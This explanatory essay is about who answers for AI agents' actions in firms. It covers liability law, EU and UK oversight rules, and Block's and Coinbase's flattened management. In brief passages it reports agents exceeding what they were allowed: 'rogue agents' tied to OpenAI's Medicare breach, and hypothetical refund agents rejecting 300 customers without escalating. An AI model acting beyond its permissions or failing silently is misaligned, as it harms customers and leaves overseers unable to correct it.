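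Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered for the company at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, Sam Altman, its chief executive, had declined to appear. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI's response "was not good enough". In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to know more before contacting those affected, but had learned that it is better to tell them early with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI hadn't reported it.

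His explanation for the delay is believable, because anyone investigating an incident wants one more fact before admitting to it. That is a good reason to set a deadline for disclosure beforehand. A DRI with a duty to notify outsiders within, say, three days would have known on 12 August what she had to do, whereas OpenAI took another 29 days. The refund shop's sample record has a similar gap, since it lists whom the supervisor must phone when the agents fail but not who tells the customers.

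Kwon's part resembles Tim Cook's after the failure of Apple Maps, since nothing public suggests that Kwon was the DRI for the agent's training or testing. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises and says it intends to "take accountability" partly by helping to develop practical ways to identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. That work could be useful, but it doesn't make any particular person explain a decision or bear its consequences.

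OpenAI told the hearing that it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. The week before, it had said that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on reviewing past activity. That is a large sum for an investigation, but OpenAI chose to spend it without a court order.

### Has anyone lost a job over an agent's actions?

There seems to be no public report of a firm disciplining a named employee for something an agent did. Firms may have done so privately, and executives who leave after a failure rarely give it as the reason. The uncertainty about why Scott Forstall left Apple is one example.

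The closest dismissals are those of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired around the start of October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. They disputed this and alleged that the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers.

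Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that the company told him only verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. Balesni said OpenAI had implied that he leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. On either account, the researchers weren't fired for what the agents did. They also warned, KJZZ reported, that the firings were discouraging their former colleagues. Blameless reviews are meant to keep staff from going silent, so a firm that dismisses its investigators needs to explain clearly which rule they broke.

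### Why the company usually pays

To win his claim of negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him wrong or misleading information, and that he reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. He did not have to identify a careless employee.

Under a rule called vicarious liability, a company often has to pay for an employee's wrongdoing even if the company itself wasn't careless. *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?*, an article by the international law firm Clifford Chance, argues that this rule doesn't fit AI agents because it first requires a human employee or representative to be responsible for the harm, and with an autonomous agent there may be no such person.

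This difficulty did not arise in *Moffatt* because Rivers judged whether the airline itself had taken reasonable care. The same reasoning would cover the refund shop's outdated policy text. It would help a victim less if a firm had tested its agents thoroughly and one still did something nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The victim might then have no one to sue successfully.

Clifford Chance suggests that companies using high-risk AI should buy compulsory insurance or pay into a shared fund, so that victims are compensated without anyone having to prove fault. New Zealand compensates accident victims in a similar way. Unlike the A-corp, this would keep responsibility with existing companies and people. Clifford Chance concedes that the scheme would probably take years to set up.

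Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company in California therefore couldn't use the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada.

Under AB 316, a defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The person suing still has to prove her case, and the law doesn't require a firm to name a responsible person. If the refund shop's payment agent misread an invoice in a way no test could have revealed, the shop could still say so, but its defence couldn't be only that the agent acted alone.

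In the European Union, a revised Product Liability Directive makes producers pay for harm from defective software and AI even if they weren't careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers harm such as injuries and property damage but not purely financial losses, so a customer wrongly denied a refund would need another legal route. The law firm Clifford Chance also sees a gap where an agent causes harm without being defective. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue developers, after criticism that it was complex and would discourage innovation.

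Criminal law has a bigger gap, because serious crimes usually require a guilty mind. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent has no legal personhood or intent, and that its user and developer may have been unable to predict what it would do. He suggests holding users strictly liable for commonly known risks, and developers liable for risks to the public. Strict liability would close much of the gap, but it could punish somebody who had taken every sensible precaution.

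The Australian Federal Police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime in the Medicare incident and hadn't started an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government has since accepted 18 recommendations from its own agencies. One is to consider a new offence for a company whose AI model causes harm that the company didn't take reasonable steps to prevent. The government also plans a regulator with the power to penalise companies that don't report incidents quickly.

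These are plans, and the government expects to bring its AI standards to parliament in 2027. The proposed offence would apply to companies, not to a named employee. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a republished newspaper report, adds that companies reporting in time will probably get some protection from penalties. This is sensible for the same reason that the refund shop should penalise Joan less for a failure she reports than for one she hides.

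### Rules about who oversees the agents

The European Union's AI Act is meant to prevent harm before anyone has to sue. It has special rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. An ordinary group of agents handling refunds probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These companies must also monitor the systems and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

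These rules cover much of what a DRI needs, except that neither article sets a minimum time an overseer must have for each decision. A regulator might count time as part of "support", but a firm shouldn't wait for a ruling before measuring it.

The AI Act also doesn't require a DRI. An overseer under Article 26 is more like the refund shop's weekend supervisor than like Joan. If a company breaks Article 26, the regulator can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Naming an overseer doesn't make her liable for the company's fine.

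The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Firms that write their registers now will have time to test whether their overseers can catch mistakes.

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework that deals with AI agents more directly than the EU's rules do and comes closer to describing a DRI, but companies aren't legally required to follow it. It recommends that companies limit what agents can do, divide responsibility clearly among the people and suppliers involved, and decide which actions need a person's approval. It also warns about automation bias, which means an approval step alone isn't enough.

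### The Senior Managers Regime

British financial firms already have a legal role that closely resembles a DRI. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, regulators approve the people who hold certain top jobs, such as chief executive or head of risk, at banks, insurers and investment firms. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that sets out which parts of the business she answers for.

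The regulators are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). Under the "duty of responsibility", they can act against a senior manager who didn't take the steps they could reasonably expect of her to prevent a breach of the rules or stop it from continuing, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains.

Doyle Clayton, another law firm, stresses that the FCA must prove both that misconduct happened in the part of the business for which the manager was responsible and that she didn't take reasonable steps. The test is what a reasonable manager with her role, responsibilities and knowledge would have done. If the FCA succeeds, it can fine her or ban her from the industry, and its rules prohibit the firm from paying the fine for her.

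Suppose Joan works at a bank instead of a shop, and her agents wrongly reject 300 fraud claims because nobody updated their policy text. She might be the DRI, but the senior manager would probably be her boss, the chief operating officer, whose statement of responsibilities covers customer claims. The bank would have to put things right for the 300 customers, and the FCA would then ask what the chief operating officer did.

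Given the same harm to customers, he would be in a good position if he had approved the agents after seeing test results, made someone responsible for policy updates, and looked into unusual rejection rates. He would be in a bad position if the technical team had warned him twice about outdated text and he had told them to carry on.

This is more forgiving than GitLab's version of the role, in which a DRI usually takes the blame when a project goes wrong. It is also closer to Holmström's principle, because the penalty depends on evidence of carelessness and not only on a bad result. A regulator still has to check whether the steps could have worked, as well as whether she wrote them down.

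A case about ordinary software shows what the regulators may expect. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many couldn't use their accounts properly afterwards. The FCA and PRA fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, who had been its chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to ensure TSB supervised its main IT supplier properly, and that he had accepted the supplier's assurances too easily.

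Abarca didn't write the software, and the supplier was a separate company in the same group. Many firms that use agents are in a similar position, since they rent the model from one supplier and may buy the rest of the system from another. A senior manager who relies only on the vendor's assurance that the system is ready probably won't have done enough. Most of the financial penalty still fell on the bank, whose fine was almost 600 times as large as Abarca's.

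### What UK regulators have said about AI

The FCA has repeatedly said that it won't write special rules for AI. Buzzacott's *AI in asset management* says the FCA confirmed this in June 2026 and will supervise AI through the existing regimes. FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, a recruiter's guide, says it is settled that AI will have no separate senior manager role. Accountability stays with the manager who runs the affected part of the business.

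That seems the right choice. If every bank had a head of AI who answered for all its agents, the executives in charge of lending or claims could deny responsibility for any failure, and the head of AI would be accountable for loan decisions she might not understand. The same reasoning supports making the head of customer service the DRI for refunds and the engineer only the technical owner.

HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that the FCA considers it reasonable to expect senior managers to understand the AI systems they are accountable for. Some in the industry have objected that it is unfair to hold managers accountable for systems they don't fully understand. The FCA's expectation is fair if it means knowing what an agent may do, how often it fails and how to stop it, but not if it means explaining why a language model chose one word over another, which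 the model's developers often can't do either.

The FCA has admitted that the standard is hard to apply. In January 2026 it launched a review, led by its executive director Sheldon Mills, of how AI will change retail finance. In a speech quoted by the software seller Aveni, Mills asked what reasonable steps look like when the model that a manager relies on updates every week. If a manager approved an agent in March after careful tests, the results may be a poor guide to how it behaves in June. A reasonable step would then be to have the tests repeated after every update, and to stop the agent when it fails them.

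In January, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the regulators and the finance ministry of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much assurance it expects from senior managers, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the FCA has committed to publishing examples of good and poor practice instead of new rules.

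Meanwhile, the vendor Aveni expects most firms to spread responsibility for an agent over several senior managers and to record this in their statements. It recommends that the responsible manager approve each deployment in writing and list the controls she relied on. Aveni sells to these firms, so it benefits if they worry about compliance, but the advice is sound. A list of controls is easy to check later, and a manager who can't complete it probably shouldn't deploy the agent.

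The regime also deals better than Microsoft's directory with a person who leaves. A stand-in can cover a senior manager's job during an unexpected absence. Since 24 April 2026, firms have had 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement, according to an FCA policy statement. Before then, they had to both apply and receive approval within 12 weeks. The candidate can do the job while the regulator decides, but has to follow the conduct rules for senior managers. An accountable person therefore can't take over unknowingly, whereas the sponsor of an agent in Entra might.

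This regime doesn't cover most firms, because they aren't in finance. They can still copy useful parts of it, especially the written statement and the test of reasonable steps. But they would lack an outside regulator, which matters because an executive who writes the rules for his own employees may not apply them to himself.

### How the pressure reaches the DRI

Outside such regimes, naming somebody as a DRI doesn't normally make her liable to customers, though she can still be liable for her own wrongdoing, such as fraud. Tim Sanders, an executive at the software marketplace G2, said in IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* that he expects liability to fall on companies and not on one employee who made a mistake, unless there was "gross individual negligence". Sanders isn't a lawyer, but this fits the cases so far.

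The firm therefore has to hold its own people responsible. When a court orders the shop to pay, the shop asks Joan, its DRI, what went wrong, and her answer may affect her bonus or her job. If the shop has no DRI, the payment may come out of the legal budget, and the people who could have prevented the failure may never hear about it.

The DRI faces only as much pressure as the law puts on the firm, unless the firm adds its own. Suppose an airline's chatbot misleads 1,000 customers, who lose C$650 each, or C$650,000 in total. Most people won't go to a tribunal over C$650. If ten do, and each wins C$812, as Moffatt did, the airline pays about C$8,120. Fixing the chatbot for C$20,000 would then cost more than ignoring the problem.

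A DRI whose bonus depends on the legal bill has the same reason to ignore it. The airline could avoid this by auditing a sample of the chatbot's answers and judging her on any errors, whether or not customers complain. It would also have to give her the C$20,000.

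## Can a company run on small teams that direct many agents?

The refund shop can name a DRI without changing the rest of its organisation. Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, has made the role part of a much bigger change. In February 2026 it cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. Chief executive Jack Dorsey said that a much smaller team with AI tools "can do more and do it better" (Thubron, 2026, *Jack Dorsey says AI is driving Block's massive layoffs*).

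On 31 March Dorsey published *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, an essay explaining what would replace the old structure, written with Roelof Botha, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia and a member of Block's board. They argue that companies have layers of managers mainly to pass information along. A leader can manage between three and eight people, they say, so the Roman army put eight soldiers under one leader, ten of those groups under a centurion, and so on up to a legion of about 5,000. Each commander gathered information from below and passed decisions down. American railways borrowed the idea from the military in the 19th century, and other companies followed. Every extra layer slows the information down, but removing one gives each leader more people to manage.

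Dorsey and Botha think AI can now carry the information. Block's employees work remotely, so their messages, code, plans and decisions leave a record. An AI system that reads all of this, which Dorsey and Botha call a company world model, could tell any employee what colleagues are building and where they are stuck. A second model would work out what customers need from their transactions.

There would be no permanent middle managers, and three roles would remain. Individual contributors would build and run the systems. DRIs would each own a problem that cuts across several teams. Player-coaches would help other people get better at their jobs while still writing code or designing products.

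### Who answers for Block's agents?

A Block DRI might spend 90 days trying to stop one kind of merchant from leaving, with full authority to draw people from the lending and interface teams. This is a fairly ordinary DRI role, much like GitLab's. In Sequoia's podcast interview *Jack Dorsey*, Dorsey says the individual contributors are the ones with agents, which might let one person do the work of ten. The DRI assembles a team of these people and owns the result. It seems to follow that the DRI also answers for what their agents do, but Dorsey and Botha don't say so.

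The 90-day term could leave running agents without an owner. Suppose a DRI has agents offer loans to restaurants that seem likely to leave Square. Fewer of them leave, and when her term ends she moves on to another problem. Four months later, many of the restaurants stop repaying, and the agents may still be making offers. A short term suits a project that ends, but agents that keep running need an owner who stays, or at least a formal handover.

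The AI may make an offer that no person decided to make. In one of Dorsey and Botha's examples, it detects that a restaurant is heading for a seasonal dip, puts together a short-term loan and offers it before the owner asks. They stress that no product manager decided to build this. They would leave ethical, novel and very high-stakes decisions to people. A single $5,000 loan is none of these, but 10,000 such loans add up to $50 million. Block could give one person lasting responsibility for the rules behind all the loans, regardless of who is running the 90-day project.

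### Coinbase's version

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, announced a similar plan on 5 May 2026, when it cut about 700 jobs, or 14% of its staff. *Coinbase didn’t just lay off 14% of its staff due to AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that chief executive Brian Armstrong wants to replace "pure managers" with player-coaches who each have at least 15 direct reports. No one would be more than five layers below him. Some teams could be one person directing agents that do the work of engineers, designers and product managers.

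Some managers already have 15 or more direct reports. The same article cites Gallup figures that put the average American manager's team at 12.1 people, up from 10.9 in 2024, and one team at Meta has 50 employees per manager. But a player-coach also has her own work. If it takes half of an eight-hour day, she has 16 minutes a day for each of 15 people. Wallstreetcn's *Coinbase CEO：AI造出超级程序员，1个人配10个AI上班*, a Chinese report of an interview with Armstrong in June, mentions teams of two to four people and one person with ten agents. If each of her 15 people directed ten agents, her part of the company would have 150 agents.

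### Why companies have layers

An economic theory of hierarchy makes it possible to check some of these numbers. In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), Luis Garicano argues that because learning takes time and effort, it would be wasteful to teach everyone how to solve rare problems. A firm does better if most workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the others to someone who has learned to solve rarer ones. If she can't solve a problem, she passes it up again.

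A simplified version gives the number of people one manager can support:

reports = *H* ÷ (*p* × (1 − *k*) × *t*)

*H* is the time the manager has each day for workers' questions, *p* is the number of problems each worker meets in a day, *k* is the share that workers solve themselves, and *t* is the time the manager spends on each problem they can't solve. Suppose each worker meets 20 problems a day and solves 90% of them. The other two take the manager 15 minutes each. If she has six hours a day for this, she can support 12 people.

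AI could let her support 24 people in either of two ways. It could help workers solve 95% of their problems, so that each sends her one question a day instead of two. Or it could summarise each exception well enough to halve the time she needs to deal with it.

The two changes affect workers' autonomy differently, though. Workers decide more for themselves when knowledge is easier to get, but when asking for help is easier, the firm can hire workers who know less and have them ask more. With the faster summaries, if workers solved only 80% of their problems, the manager's team would return to 12 and she would make twice as many of the decisions. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues found both patterns among American and European manufacturers in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014). Software that gave people better information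 was associated with more autonomy and wider spans of control, while internal networks that made communication easier were associated with less autonomy.

An engineer could use Block's world model to make decisions without a manager, and Dorsey could use it to inspect any part of the company. He has said that delegating too much was one of his recurring mistakes, and that ideally all 6,000 employees would report to him. A company with no middle managers could therefore be highly centralised.

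The arithmetic of layers shows how big a change he wants. Dorsey put Block's maximum depth at about five levels in the podcast, and wanted two or three by the end of the year. If everyone who manages people has the same number of reports, a company of 6,000 needs roughly these teams:

| Levels below the chief executive | Reports per manager |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 or 6 |
| 4 | 8 or 9 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 2 | 77 |
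| 1 | 6,000 |

For a company to go from five levels to three, each employee would have to take up about 70% less of a manager's time, and to go to two levels, about 93% less. If managers also became player-coaches, spending half their time on their own work, going to three levels would require a cut of about 85%.

Coinbase's target is much easier to meet. If each manager has 15 reports, about 4,300 people fit into four levels, so its limit of five leaves some slack. In LeadDev's *Coinbase flattens management and trims workforce in AI-driven restructure* (2026), Hywel Carver, the founder of Skiller Whale, suggested why fewer layers might work there. He said developers no longer have to keep so much of the code in their heads, and technical chiefs no longer have to remember so much about the company, so both have room for a broader view.

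### What changes when the workers are agents

Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs added AI to this kind of model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025). Their results depend on how much the AI knows. If autonomous AI can do only what routine workers do, it takes over routine work, and the better routine workers become problem solvers. The remaining workers, including the AI, therefore need more help. Firms become smaller and less productive, and problem solvers make more of the decisions.

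If the AI knows as much as the experts, it instead takes over some of the problem solving, and people move into routine work. Many of these workers used to be experts, so they need help less often. Firms become larger and more productive, and workers decide more for themselves. The whole economy produces more in both cases, even when the typical firm shrinks.

Dorsey's plan looks more like the second case when an engineer gets from the world model what she used to get from her manager. A person directing ten junior-level agents looks more like the first. Agents work fast, so they run into exceptions quickly. If an agent handles 100 tasks a day, needs help with 10% of them, and each of those takes 15 minutes of its supervisor's time, it uses two and a half hours of the supervisor's day. Someone with six hours a day can direct only two such agents. Directing ten would require agents that handle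 at least 97.6% of their tasks alone.

These formulas assume that workers know when they need help. An experienced clerk usually does, but the refund agents rejected 300 customers without asking anyone. The exceptions that agents refer to a supervisor limit how many agents she can direct, and the mistakes they don't notice further limit how many she can answer for.

### What else do managers do?

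Managers did more than pass messages along, even in the Roman army. They judge people's work, settle disputes and teach, and they answer for results. Dorsey and Botha have given several of these jobs to somebody:

| A manager's job | Who does it in Block's plan |
|---|---|
| Pass on information | The company world model |
| Set strategy and priorities | DRIs |
| Teach people their craft | Player-coaches |
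| Steer the system and check that others steer it well | Everyone, with Dorsey as an extra check |
| Settle disputes between DRIs | Not specified |
| Answer for the agents' work | Not specified |

Disputes could be a problem, because every DRI has full authority to draw on the same teams. If two of them want the same lending engineer, both are entitled to her. Normally a shared boss would decide. Suppose Block has 200 DRIs, and each is in one such dispute every three months. Since each dispute involves two DRIs, that makes 100 disputes a quarter, or about three every two working days. In the flattest version of the plan, they would all go to Dorsey. AI could estimate the value of each DRI's project for him, but he would still have to turn one of them down.

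There is decent evidence that managers affect results. In *The Value of Bosses* (2015), Edward Lazear, Kathryn Shaw and Christopher Stanton studied workers at a large services company that recorded their output by computer. Replacing one of the worst bosses with one of the best raised a team's output by more than adding a tenth worker to a team of nine would. Most of the effect came from bosses teaching workers skills that lasted. This supports Block's decision to keep player-coaches, but it also suggests a drawback to giving each of them too many people to teach. In *People and Process, Suits and Innovators* (2012), Ethan Mollick found that in the video game industry, individual managers explained much more of the difference in games' revenue than individual designers did.

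In *Intelligence Over Hierarchy*, Carlo Torniai asks how a DRI could challenge the world model's recommendation with no formal way to escalate the dispute, and who would check the model's priorities if they drifted. Suppose the model recommends more lending because lending brings in transactions, but a DRI thinks the borrowers are in trouble. Under a traditional structure she could complain to her manager, who might ignore her, but at Block it isn't clear whom she would complain to.

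Dorsey and Botha partly answered this in the podcast, where both said that AI wouldn't make most of the decisions. Botha thinks AI helps to align people, while managers choose the goals and staff correct its course. But someone needs the authority to correct it, and a DRI who answers for the loans should be able to stop them without needing the system's approval.

### Zappos, Valve and HubSpot

Other companies have tried to do without managers. The online shoe retailer Zappos adopted Holacracy, a system that replaces managers' titles with self-organising groups, and the games company Valve operated without a formal hierarchy. Dorsey and Botha acknowledge that many people left Zappos and that Valve's model was hard to extend beyond a few hundred people. Brian Halligan, who hosted the podcast, said that he abolished titles and organisation charts at his software company HubSpot when it was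 about four years old. Employees hated the change, and he restored both after about nine months.

Dorsey and Botha argue that these companies struggled because they had no technology that could do the hierarchy's work, and Halligan agrees that HubSpot lacked one. This plausibly explains slow or badly coordinated decisions, but not every difficulty. Jeri Ellsworth, a former Valve engineer, said in a 2013 interview that the company had a hidden layer of powerful managers and felt like high school. Her complaint was about power, which better information wouldn't necessarily have fixed. Torniai makes the related point that people also rely on a hierarchy to know who decides and how they can advance, which may be why Halligan's employees missed their titles.

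Naming DRIs could help with hidden power, because everyone can at least see who is supposed to decide. Valve did not have an equivalent role on every project, so its experience isn't a direct test of Block's plan.

### When a small team misses something

Shrinking a team also removes people who might notice a problem. Suppose each member of a team has a 20% chance of spotting a problem with its agents in a given week. If they look independently, a team of ten has an 89% chance of spotting it, a team of three has a 49% chance, and someone working alone has a 20% chance.

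This makes large teams look better than they are, because people in a team of ten often assume that someone else is checking. One person who knows she is responsible for the agents might check much more carefully than any of the ten, but she would have to catch 89% of problems to match the whole team.

Someone also has to take over when she is away. If she is absent on 10% of working days, a one-person team has nobody in charge on those days. Adding a second person who is absent equally often, but independently, reduces this to 1%. A stand-in could use Block's world model to find out what the agents are doing and why, but would still need permission to stop them and enough experience to recognise a bad answer. A one-person team should therefore have a named deputy who sometimes runs the agents herself, even though this reduces the saving.

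### What has happened at Block

Block's business has grown since the cut. Its gross profit rose 22% from a year earlier to $3.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Observer. CNA (2026) reports that adjusted operating income, the company's preferred measure of profit, rose from $480 million to $923 million. In August, Dorsey said that Block was developing and shipping products faster despite losing nearly half its staff, and that other businesses could copy the strategy (Adams, 2026).

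But Block was already growing quickly before it cut anyone. The Block's *Jack Dorsey’s Block sees nearly $2 billion in bitcoin revenue in Q3* gives the growth rate for the third quarter of 2025, and Munis (2026), in *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete*, gives it for the fourth:

| Period | Growth in gross profit |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 18% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025, the last before the cut | 24% |
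| All of 2026, as Block forecast on the day of the cut | 18% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 22% |
| All of 2026, as Block forecast in November | 22% |

The best sign for Dorsey is that Block now expects to beat the forecast it made when it announced the cut. But growth hasn't clearly accelerated, and companies often set forecasts they expect to beat. Still, Block has lost 40% of its staff without a visible slowdown, which is notable if it lasts.

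Gross profit per employee is a less useful measure, although Botha mentions it as a possible goal. If Block still has about 6,000 employees, its quarterly gross profit per employee has risen by about 86% since the end of 2025. The staff cut alone would have raised it by 67%, even with no growth in gross profit.

Block's losses on loans and other customer debts rose 65.6% to $601.7 million, growing much faster than gross profit. Block subtracts these losses after calculating gross profit, so the 22% figure leaves them out. The increase of about $238 million equalled about two-fifths of the gross profit that Block added over the year.

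This doesn't show that AI, or a shortage of staff, led to bad lending. Block is lending more, and a bigger loan book normally brings bigger losses. Its chief financial officer, Amrita Ahuja, told Reuters that repayment rates on Borrow, Cash App's loan product, were strong. To judge whether lending decisions had got worse, an outsider would need to compare losses per dollar lent on loans of the same type and age. Lending is still a good place to look for hidden mistakes, because a bad loan counts as a sale when it is made and may not become a loss for months.

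The restructuring also cost $495 million, or roughly $120,000 for each job it removed. Dorsey said in the podcast that his team took under three weeks to decide how many people to keep. They estimated how many Block needed to keep its services running, how many to satisfy regulators, and how many to grow and rebuild the company. They added a buffer in case of mistakes, and he admitted they made some. Block has reportedly rehired some of the people it dismissed.

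Observer also mentions a reported second round of layoffs in early November, although Dorsey had defended the size of the February cut partly by arguing that one big cut is better for morale than a series of small ones.

### What has happened at Coinbase

Coinbase's results are even weaker evidence about its structure. Its revenue in the third quarter fell 35% from a year earlier to $1.215 billion, according to RTTNews' *Coinbase Global, Inc. Profit Advances In Q3* (2026). Its net income rose to $719 million, but $715 million of this came from a rise in the value of cryptocurrency that Coinbase owns, according to finanzen.at's *Coinbase Profit Is Mostly Crypto Gains* (2026). Without that and other investment gains, it earned $78 million.

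Some of the business did better. Coinbase (2026) reports that its share of cryptocurrency trading rose for the fourth quarter in a row. The increases began before the May restructuring, so the player-coaches can't account for all of them.

The critics' case has also been weak. Coinbase's website went down within two days of the layoffs, and its blockchain, Base, later stopped for about two hours. Protos' *Coinbase ‘I was fired’ memes revive on X amid Base outage* concludes that the layoffs probably had nothing to do with the website failure. A faulty block of transactions stopped Base, which had also gone down in August 2025, long before the cuts.

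In July four senior Coinbase executives left or changed jobs within about two weeks. One of them, Jesse Pollak, stepped back from leading the Base app after his strategy for it failed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Four Coinbase Executives Exit Or Shift Roles In Just Over Two Weeks* (2026). This looks like a DRI answering for a result, although a person chose the strategy that failed, and nobody has linked the failure to agents or to the new structure.

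Armstrong said in November that people at Coinbase still review every change that agents prepare, according to EconoTimes' *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong Uses Personal Dashboard to Review AI Agent Work* (2026). Wallstreetcn reports him saying that the company's best engineers can complete 100 pull requests a week. If each takes a colleague 20 minutes to review, one such engineer creates about 33 hours of reviewing a week, which is nearly a full-time job. A one-person team would then need a second person to review its work, unless the reviews were much quicker.

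### Why these results don't test the structure

Block and Coinbase each changed too much at once to be a clean test of the new roles. Within about a year, Block cut its staff, adopted better AI tools, removed layers of management and expanded its lending. It had already reorganised by function and limited its layers before February, so even comparing results before and after the cut wouldn't isolate the effect of the new roles. The American economy also grew at its fastest pace in a year in the third quarter, which helped Block because it earns money when people spend. Coinbase's results depend heavily on cryptocurrency prices.

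One-off items also make single quarters harder to interpret. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that a tariff refund added about two percentage points to Square's second-quarter gross profit growth, though this roughly offset a one-off payment from the year before.

The companies also have reasons to emphasise AI. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some chief executives present layoffs as a gain in efficiency because investors would otherwise see them as a sign of trouble. Block's shares rose more than 20% after it announced the cut, according to Kurtenbach (2026). Dorsey also now has a product to sell, because in November Block launched Builderlab, a platform that offers other companies the kind of AI tools Block uses. Coinbase openly gave the cryptocurrency downturn as a second reason for its layoffs.

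McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, covers many more companies. It found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Only 37% of firms reported any effect on operating profit, little changed from a year earlier. Using more agents may not soon raise profit, but McKinsey didn't compare firms that have DRIs and player-coaches with firms that have ordinary managers.

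Block could test this better than any outsider by introducing the new roles in some teams several months before others, while leaving their staffing and AI tools the same. It could then compare errors, customer complaints and loan losses as well as output. One study used the staggered spread of AI use at a software company in a similar way. A year of such results would be better evidence than several more quarters of gross profit.

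Even if Block succeeds, its approach might not work at other companies. Dorsey thinks others can follow his example, but Torniai points out that a factory technician may hear that a bearing is failing before any sensor detects it, and that no world model can use knowledge nobody has written down. In Germany, France and the Netherlands, a company would also have to consult its works council before a reorganisation like Block's, which could take years.

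### Is the signature the valuable part?

If agents make most work cheap, companies may earn more from guaranteeing the work than from doing it. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to adopt a "sandwich" structure, in which people decide what they want, machines do it, and people check the result and accept responsibility for it. They predict that profits will move towards whoever can insure a result, and call the sale of such guarantees "Liability-as-a-Service".

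Suppose software can prepare a small company's tax return for $10. An accountant spends half an hour checking and signing it, at a cost of $60. Once in every 200 returns she misses a mistake and has to pay $5,000, or $25 per return on average. She needs to charge at least $95, and nearly 90% of that pays for checking the return and covering the mistakes she misses. If better software cuts the $10 to $1, she still needs to charge at least $86.

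Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, explain which work is likely to follow this pattern. They distinguish the value of a finished task from the value of being able to defend it afterwards. A general-purpose AI model can copy much of the value of the finished task, but a client may also need the evidence, the review history and the signature of someone authorised to sign. They call these "accountability assets".

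In their theory, whether a firm can safely buy a piece of work from outside depends on how much the work costs to check and whether someone else can take responsibility for it. Work that is cheap to check and easy to guarantee can become a component that any company's agents use. If either condition fails, the firm should keep control of the evidence and the approval. Many firms will buy some work and keep some in-house. The refund shop could rent a claim reader, because anyone can compare its summary with the customer's message, but keep its own refund rules, decision log and DRI.

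Hydari and Muzaffar also describe "rule debt", which builds up when a company's rules move out of its managed systems and into informal instructions for agents, where they have no owner, version history or test record. The outdated return period in the second agent's policy text, which caused the shop's problem, is a small example. A company that replaces managers with agents may accumulate a lot of this debt, because many of the rules that managers applied were never in a system.

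The theory has illustrations from fields such as law and auditing, but nobody has yet tested its predictions on data. It is most convincing where the law or a profession requires a signature, and less so for routine work such as a $40 refund, where the customer won't pay extra to have a named person approve it.

A signature is also only valuable if the person signing can judge the work. Catalini and colleagues describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts write down what they know, the firm trains AI on it, and the firm then needs fewer experts. Block's world model could have this effect, because it depends on employees recording as much of their work as possible. Each step saves money, but the people signing may eventually have little expertise beyond what is already in the system they are supposed to check.

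Most of the value would go to the firm, since clients usually pay for its name and its ability to compensate them if the work goes wrong. An independent accountant can raise her price when she takes on more risk, but a salaried DRI can't unless she negotiates before accepting the role. If Coinbase asks one employee to answer for work that ten people used to do, she has a good case for more pay and an even better case for a deputy and enough time to check the work.
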